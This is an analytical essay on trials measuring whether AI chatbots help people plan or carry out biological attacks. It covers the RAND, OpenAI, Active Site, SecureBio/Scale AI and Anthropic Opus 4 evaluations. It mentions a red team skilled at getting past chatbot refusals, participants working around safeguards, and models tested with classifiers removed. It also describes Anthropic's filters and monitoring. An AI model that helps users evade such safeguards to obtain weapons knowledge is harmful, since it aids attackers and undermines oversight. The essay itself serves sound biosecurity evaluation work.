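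The chatbots may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect. With only 12 teams, it could detect a difference of about one point, and Mouton and colleagues estimated that confirming a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. Their figures imply a 95% range for the true effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would be real help, but it would raise the average plan only from 3.5 to 4.3, still in the range RAND called "problematic". The study is therefore good evidence that these chatbots did not turn a typical team's bad plan into a workable one, but it cannot rule out a smaller benefit.

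### Refusals and the people on the team

The chat logs and interviews suggest why the chatbots added so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers and sometimes ask several times. The LLM B team in the first scenario said it had been "successful getting the information" it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12. People can evidently feel helped by a chatbot without doing better, which is another reason to be cautious about the praise from former Boko Haram members.

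The refusals also weaken RAND's main conclusion, that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models, because a refusal reveals little about what information a model could provide. RAND measured what the chatbots added with their safeguards in place, which is the right test for someone worried about those two products. The study could not show what the same models would have added without safeguards, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested such models.

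Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on the third scenario. Two of them had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest of all 15 teams. RAND had no similar team without a chatbot, so nobody knows whether the chatbots helped them. This is a serious gap, because the warnings of 2023 were mostly about people without scientific training.

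The other extra team consisted of people skilled at getting past a chatbot's refusals. It scored 5.24, the highest of all. The researchers traced its success to diligent reading of academic papers and not to the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence that the safeguards had been hiding a real danger. The score was also inflated, because only four experts assessed the plan and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, the team would have come second.

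Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. This makes a small trial less reliable, because a group that happens to get two unusually good teams will have a higher average whether or not its chatbot helps.

### OpenAI's trial

OpenAI avoided some of these problems by testing many more people, and testing them individually. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 experts, who had biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group both GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet.

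Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks concerned different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into one complete plan. Specialists from the firm Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out). They also graded innovation, and OpenAI recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

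The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, with its safeguards. These were the average gains from having GPT-4:

| Gain in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the gains was statistically significant. People did not work faster with GPT-4, find the tasks easier, or give noticeably more inventive answers.

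This trial can't show whether chatbots help experts more than beginners, because the experts also had a less restricted model than the students. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent time trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI also warned against comparing the two groups closely, because the students were older and better educated than it had planned, with a median age of 25.

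The gains in completeness may partly reflect writing style, because GPT-4 produces long, detailed answers, while a person using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down. The accuracy scores have a different weakness, which Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, so a person with one gap could score about the same as someone who knew almost nothing. The difference between them is large for an attacker who can ask follow-up questions, because one gap is much easier to fill than many.

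### The dispute over significance

The experts' gain in accuracy was almost a full point. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had not adjusted for the number of tests it ran.

Such adjustments guard against false alarms, which become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures and five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, each comparison would have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 50 of them would produce two or three on average. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so a researcher who reported only the best result would usually be reporting a false alarm.

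OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, a p-value must be below 0.001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real effects much easier to miss. Suppose a chatbot helps enough that its average user beats about three-quarters of the control group. A trial with 25 people in each group would detect this almost 80% of the time at the usual threshold, but only about 23% of the time at the corrected one.

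Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies' claims, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The correction for multiple comparisons is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear question in mind. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test of total accuracy. Marcus thought OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

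He was right about this. Fifty separate tests can help show which tasks GPT-4 improves, but they are a poor way to find out whether it helps at all. Still, the uncorrected result is not overwhelming. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and so reach significance more easily than tests that also allow for worse performance. Accuracy was also one of five measures, and choosing it after seeing the data carries some of the risk that the correction guards against. Naming the main measure before the trial avoids that problem.

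Some of Marcus's other arguments were weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 were more likely to score at least 8 out of 10 on each of the five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the five results are not independent. If the better biologists were assigned by chance to the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all five. He also pointed out that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of the 25 without it, and called them four times as likely to succeed. With only five high scorers in all, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

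GPT-4 probably gave experts a modest gain in accuracy, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI's phrase "at most" was too strong because it implies an upper limit on the effect, and OpenAI said the trial was so small that it could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI wrote that in tests of dangerous abilities, missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, whereas standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms. This is a good argument against the correction OpenAI used. Recruiting more people would reduce both kinds of error, but OpenAI had kept the trial small partly because every participant learns something about making biological threats.

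The RAND and OpenAI results also conflict less than they appear to. RAND's average effect was slightly negative, but its range of plausible effects included a moderate benefit. OpenAI tested a less restricted model on short, well-defined tasks, where a chatbot was more likely to help than in RAND's seven-week project. Both results are consistent with the chatbots of 2023 helping somewhat with particular questions but being unable to make a bad plan workable.

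### What a written plan leaves out

Participants in both trials only produced documents, and nobody bought materials, handled a microbe or tried to make anything work. Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out a plan to be harder than writing one, and OpenAI said that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, because RAND had tested only planning and OpenAI had tested only finding information.

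Leaving out laboratory work could make the results overstate or understate the risk. If most of the difficulty lies in that work, an extra point for a written answer may barely raise the chance of an attack. But an attacker in a laboratory could also describe a failed experiment to a chatbot and ask what went wrong, and a trial that ends with a written plan would not measure that help. Later researchers put beginners in a real laboratory to find out.

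The trials also left open the second point in *Propaganda or Science*, whether lack of information is what stops people. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how easily they could find dangerous instructions online without AI. Since biological attacks are nonetheless rare, they inferred that the main obstacle is probably something else, such as access to a laboratory or expertise. That is plausible, but attacks could also be rare because hardly anyone wants to commit one. A case in RAND's report suggests that lack of knowledge can be an obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use a biological weapon and failed, according to Mouton and colleagues, because its members did not understand the bacterium they were working with. The cult had people, money and the will to kill, so a knowledgeable adviser might have made a difference.

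### How people used the results

The headlines supported those who thought the danger was exaggerated. RAND's press release said that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, a much broader claim than a study of 12 teams could support. DailyAI, a news site, found it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, covered OpenAI's trial under the title *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and said the additional risk was negligible. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result "good news, sort of".

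Gizmodo suspected that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers. In October 2023 President Biden had issued an executive order that required developers of the most advanced models to test whether those models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, but it also published the footnote that its critics used against it, and it had the unrestricted version of GPT-4, which an independent trial would have lacked. Walsh saw this as a lasting difficulty, because companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own products, while outsiders may not get access to the versions that most need testing.

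People who wanted more caution cited the same numbers. Marcus wrote that OpenAI's paper should leave readers "more worried than comforted", since a single malicious expert who got past the last obstacle could cause a catastrophe, and GPT-5 might help more than GPT-4 had. Mouton warned that future chatbots might close the knowledge gap that those of 2023 could not. OpenAI called for more research and described its trial as an early version of a "tripwire" that would signal when a model needed more caution.

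The trial could not have informed the decision to release GPT-4, because the public had been using the model since 2023. As an early warning for later models, it lacked a clear threshold for danger. OpenAI treated accuracy scores of 8 or more as a sign of increased concern, but admitted that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Without knowing that, a company and its critics can disagree about whether a gain of 0.88 points is mild or alarming.

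By 2025 both organisations had published much more pessimistic assessments. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper by different researchers, argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, and cited examples of such guidance. That June, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). In a post on preparing for future AI capabilities in biology, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Amodei had predicted in July 2023 that the danger would arrive in two to three years, and OpenAI's warning came just under two years later. This gives his forecast some support, though a company's expectation about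 its next models is not a measurement of how much they add to an attacker's abilities.

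## Two larger trials that seem to disagree: the laboratory and the computer

Participants in the RAND and OpenAI trials produced only written answers. In February 2026 two teams published larger studies of how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners in biology. In one, beginners did the work by hand in a laboratory, and about as many completed the main tasks without AI as with it. In the other, done on computers, AI more than tripled the share of hard biology questions that beginners got right. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, called the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory about this risk with evidence. People who think the danger is exaggerated and people who want tighter controls can each cite one of them, but the results conflict less than the headlines suggest.

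### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots before being assigned to a group.

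Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Staff taught them only safety. Each task came with a goal but no method, so participants had to work out what to do, which machines to use and which supplies to pick from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The tasks used low-risk materials, and Active Site designed them so that they did not combine into anything dangerous.

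The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. These stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two of the five tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette, which everyone did first, and measuring an amount of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues named their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. This avoided the dispute that followed OpenAI's trial over which of many comparisons should count. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

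| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Joining DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

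### Four people against five

The main result depends on the nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. If two more participants with AI had finished, their group would have led by six to five. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A trial of this size would clearly have detected a gap that wide. But with only five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, about two and a half times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten successes with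 AI. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on completion, but it would probably have missed a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about the effect and revises them using the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This figure is a prediction about a hypothetical task that no participant attempted, though people sometimes quote it as the result of the trial. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the fact, which is a reason to trust it less than the main measure, but it uses the results of everyone in the trial rather than depending on nine people.

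The best evidence that AI helped comes from the task of growing cells. The AI group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.025). That result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests.

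Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, at 21 of them, more people with AI than without it had completed the step. The steps are not separate tests, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four. A group that gets more people started will therefore tend to stay ahead at later steps even if AI gives them no further help. The pattern suggests that AI helped people begin, which could matter outside a trial, where a beginner has more than eight weeks and may eventually finish.

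Based on these numbers, I think AI gave a modest benefit, clearest for growing cells and absent for joining DNA. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the other two core tasks. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus, and five of them completed the other two tasks.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot that pointed the same way. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

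On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Even if AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial of ten people would reach statistical significance only about one time in seven. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

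Staff also helped participants who were stuck, which makes the success rates hard to interpret for either group. The researchers learned more from watching people work. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. An expert would notice the mistake at once and move on, but a beginner may spend an hour looking for the button. The text-only version chosen for the final study seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

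### Hard questions on a computer

In the computer study, Zhang and colleagues from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets related to biosecurity. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, worked on two sets of longer coding and design problems, usually one problem each. A random draw decided who got AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

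Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, so it overstates the gain in accuracy. Someone who is right 5% of the time gives one right answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives one for every 4.6, or an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an uplift of about 3.4 times, or about 12 percentage points.

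Beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions for which there were expert scores. On practical questions about virology, beginners with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts using the internet and 5% for beginners without AI. On questions about human pathogens, the scores were 41%, 31% and 10%. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, by 33% to 25%. The comparison probably slightly overstates how well the beginners did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

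The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. In molecular biology, they scored 49% alone, about twice the beginners' score. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when two models disagreed. Checking is sensible, but a beginner who knows less than the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Participants did beat the models on one collection of very difficult questions, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model.

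AI did not improve scores on one long virology problem. People scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so participants had to read rather than search for information. That explanation fits the idea that chatbots help most with finding information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence either way.

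The study has other weaknesses. Six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people, who may not be typical and who alternated between conditions on a fixed schedule instead of a random one. A few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for a gain as large as the one on virology. A bigger problem is that the study concludes AI may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", although its participants did no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues call the effect in real laboratories an urgent open question.

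They also report that 90% of the people with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure is worrying for developers who rely on refusals, though many biology questions are ordinary scientific ones that there is no reason for a model to refuse.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a ratio can be large only when the starting point is low. Beginners without AI answered about 5% of the computer questions correctly, so there was room for a twentyfold improvement. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and a perfect tool could have multiplied that by only 1.8. The gains in percentage points were nearly the same, about 12 on the computer and 14 for growing cells. But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because joining DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA also had low starting points, and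 AI brought much smaller gains there or none.

The tasks also test different skills. On a computer, a person who copies a correct answer from the model gets full marks without understanding it. In a laboratory, a beginner with the correct answer still has to find the right bottle, keep the sample clean and notice when something has gone wrong. A mistake with living cells can also set the work back a week, which is more serious than losing one mark on a question.

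Many participants in the laboratory also made poor use of the models. According to Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment may give a model more detail than a beginner can describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so longer training in how to use chatbots might not have helped much.

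The models' advice was sometimes wrong. Joining DNA was the only task at which the AI group did worse. When Hong and colleagues planned the size of the trial, they had assumed that AI would help most with this task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%. Much of the task is choosing the right pieces from a list, which a person can do at a desk and which looks well suited to a chatbot.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined where the AI group went wrong in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND. Sixty people in the group requested materials for the task, and the original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the physical lab work. But many had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in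 their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a wrong choice on paper and 17 had a workable plan that they could not carry out. If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, a rate of 32% for the whole group, against 18% for the internet group. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. Still, errors that developers can fix could account for a large share of the missing uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

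### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that chatbots can produce biological attackers usually argue that the work requires tacit knowledge, which has to come from practice beside an expert and which better text won't supply. Brent and McKelvey reject this argument in their RAND paper. They described a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how scientists make viruses. From these cases they listed what a technical project needs to succeed, and argued that a model can put those things into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about making a virus and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security.

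The Norwegian case shows that an outsider can acquire such skills, but he did so long before ChatGPT existed, so the case is weak evidence about AI. We also can't tell from one success how many people tried the same thing and gave up, and chemistry differs from work with living cells. As for Brent and McKelvey's conversations with chatbots, a researcher who knows the subject can ask the right question and recognise a good answer. The laboratory trial tested whether beginners could do the same, mostly with newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey had questioned, and found no significant gain in completing the core tasks.

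Yet the trial also supports their view in a way that sceptics tend to overlook. Nine of 153 beginners taught themselves all three core tasks in about 150 hours, and five of the nine had no AI. Growing cells supposedly depends on habits of cleanliness and an eye for healthy cells, which students normally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. If one beginner in 17 can learn the core tasks in eight weeks, their difficulty will stop most people who are merely curious but offers little protection against someone who is patient.

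In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on their own laboratory experience to make a similar case. They and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on attackers' inexperience to keep people safe.

The trial cannot show how far they are right, because it left out several obstacles. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and all materials, and it simplified some of the tasks. Participants completed separate exercises and never had to connect them into one project. A real attacker would have to buy supplies without attracting attention and would have no trained staff nearby to prevent accidents. The success rates are better evidence of whether beginners can learn the techniques than of whether they could make a weapon.

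The two sides may also be using one term for several things. Beginners lack physical skill, such as a steady hand, and judgement about what a result means. They also lack ordinary information that experts rarely write down, which a good model could supply. The analysis of the DNA task suggests that failures people had blamed on poor physical skill often began with bad information.

### What forecasters expected

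Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the outcome. Superforecasters are people with a strong forecasting record.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
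| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts of how well beginners would do were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was at first. But the virologists may have been the closest on the size of the uplift. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

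The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the results of the trial, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The result surprised most of them, but the small change was reasonable because the trial provided little evidence about moderate effects.

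The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without. That result would raise their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the whole 0.3% came from beginners whose success rose fivefold, the risk would reach 1.5%. An estimate of 0.7% implies that about a third of the risk rises in proportion to beginners' success and the rest stays the same. That is plausible, since accidents at professional laboratories and attacks by governments do not depend on what beginners can do.

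An extra 0.4 percentage points would mean an average of 400 additional deaths a year if such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, and 40,000 if it killed ten million. People who agree about the uplift can still disagree about whether it justifies withholding a model because they have outbreaks of different sizes in mind.

The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to reach 7% in a real repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. Those predictions now look low because they allow for little improvement from models that have stopped making some of the errors behind the 2025 result. The forecasters also made them before the analysis of the DNA task appeared.

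### Whether beginners are the right people to test

Researchers choose beginners partly because there are many of them and partly for convenience. They can easily recruit 150 people who know almost nothing, and dividing them at random will probably produce two similar groups. Experts vary much more. A virologist with 20 years of experience and a recent graduate may both count as experts, and a few unusually good people can change the result of a small trial.

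Critics reply that the attackers of the past were rarely beginners. People with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and a senior researcher at a US government laboratory was probably responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A person with some training knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer, and may need help with only one step. If experts benefit first, a developer who waits for a positive result in a trial with beginners may already have given dangerous help to an expert.

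The number of potential attackers supports the other side of the argument. If a country had 200 million adults with no training in biology and two million with some, and one person in a million in each group tried to cause an epidemic, there would be 200 untrained attackers and two trained ones.

| | Would-be attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
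| Untrained | 200 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02 |
| Some training | 2 | 1% | 5% | 0.08 |

With these invented numbers, the trained group adds four times as much risk as the untrained group, although it is a hundredth the size. If AI raised the untrained group's success to 0.1% instead, that group would add more than twice as much risk as the trained one. Researchers would have to measure both groups to know which adds more risk.

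Active Site's trial does offer a hint about people in between. Half of its participants were studying biological subjects but were new to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on how well participants grew cells depended on earlier experience with biology. However, the differences within the group were small, and the trial had too few people to detect anything but a strong pattern.

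Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, accepts much of the criticism. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, he says that the trial directly addressed only one danger and that researchers should start designing trials with experts now. He expects expert trials to be substantially harder because experts are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Developers have already tested experts on written plans, which avoids the hardest of these problems because it involves no laboratory work.

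Other design choices affect the result in both directions. Participants had models without safety classifiers, so they could get answers that the public versions might have blocked. But they could not post questions on forums or email a scientist, as a real attacker could. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, which is a weaker motive than a fanatic's. Except for the missing classifiers, these conditions were the same for both groups, so they affect overall success more than the difference between the groups.

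### Results that age within months

According to METR, developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants got access to those from the three companies, but most of the work was over by then. GPT-5 arrived in the seventh of the eight weeks. Active Site published its results six months after the last session, when a reader could fairly object that they described old products.

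In November 2026 OpenAI published a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from everyday experiments, including failed ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and describes where models still fall short. Beginners in the trial needed help with interpreting confusing results, among other things, so better scores on these tasks are a reason to expect more uplift. As the computer study showed, however, a person may get much less out of a model than the model can do alone.

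New models will not change the trial's figure of 6.6%, because it describes what beginners can do with the internet and no AI. Righetti considers this baseline one of the main benefits of the work, since experts had disagreed so widely about it. If a later trial finds that 20% succeed with AI, people can compare that result with the 6.6%. The estimate of 1.42 will go out of date sooner, because it applies to a particular group of models and to people who were still learning how to use them.

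Money is less of an obstacle to repeating the trial than staff time. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between Righetti's figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million, but four people spent more than a year on it. Righetti proposes large trials about every six months, with quick benchmarks for each new model in between, and he wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

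This schedule would leave a developer running a model for months before anyone had measured how much it helps attackers. Righetti thinks that may be tolerable for a model on the company's own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if the results are bad. He says this reasoning fails for releases that nobody can reverse, including those of all open-weight models.

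## Claude Opus 4: restrictions adopted because uplift could not be ruled out

In May 2025, nine months before Active Site published its results, Anthropic did much of what Righetti recommends. It released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards against biological weapons, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anyone could still use Opus 4, but filters restricted access to some biological information.

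### The threshold and the burden of proof

Anthropic ties its safeguards to capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments from 2023. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it can substantially help people with only a basic scientific or technical education to get, make or use CBRN weapons. The policy then requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which combine stronger filters with tighter security. Earlier Claude models had ASL-2 protections, which relied mainly on training the model to refuse.

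Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that a model also needs ASL-3 if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic has to find evidence of safety before it can use the weaker safeguards, so it built most of its tests to rule danger out. A low score is evidence that the model lacks an ability, but a high score only means that the test cannot rule that ability out.

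Fewer and fewer tests can rule out uplift. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests. Anthropic's previous model had already beaten human experts on a virology test where they average 22%.

### The trial behind the decision

Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose as the comparison because they are the easiest alternative to get. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans on their key steps, and Anthropic published the average scores in the system card for Opus 4 and the less capable Sonnet 4.

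| | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and 5 times or more as worrying. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

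That judgement was reasonable because the trial was small. If the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8.

The scoring also had a flaw. The internet group averaged 25%, so a perfect score would have been only four times as high, and no model, however dangerous, could have reached the worrying level of 5 in this trial. To pass even the lower threshold, people using Opus 4 would have needed to average 70%.

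Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model also made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a sign of dangerous ability. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and far below the 27 that would have caused concern.

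Anthropic had partly decided on the restrictions before it had the test results. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not found them necessary, because it expected to need them soon and wanted practice. The tests had more influence on the decision about Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the old ASL-2 safeguards because its scores were lower.

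Anthropic was open about how little it had established. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the possibility that AI could help individuals make and use CBRN weapons as "not yet empirically established" and said that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics.

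### What the safeguards block, and whom

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic assumed that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it designed the classifiers to make such sustained help hard to get. They were not meant to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact, and Anthropic accepted that protection would be weaker against someone who needed only a little guidance.

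Slower programs check conversations afterwards for attempts the classifiers missed, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report weaknesses. It also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

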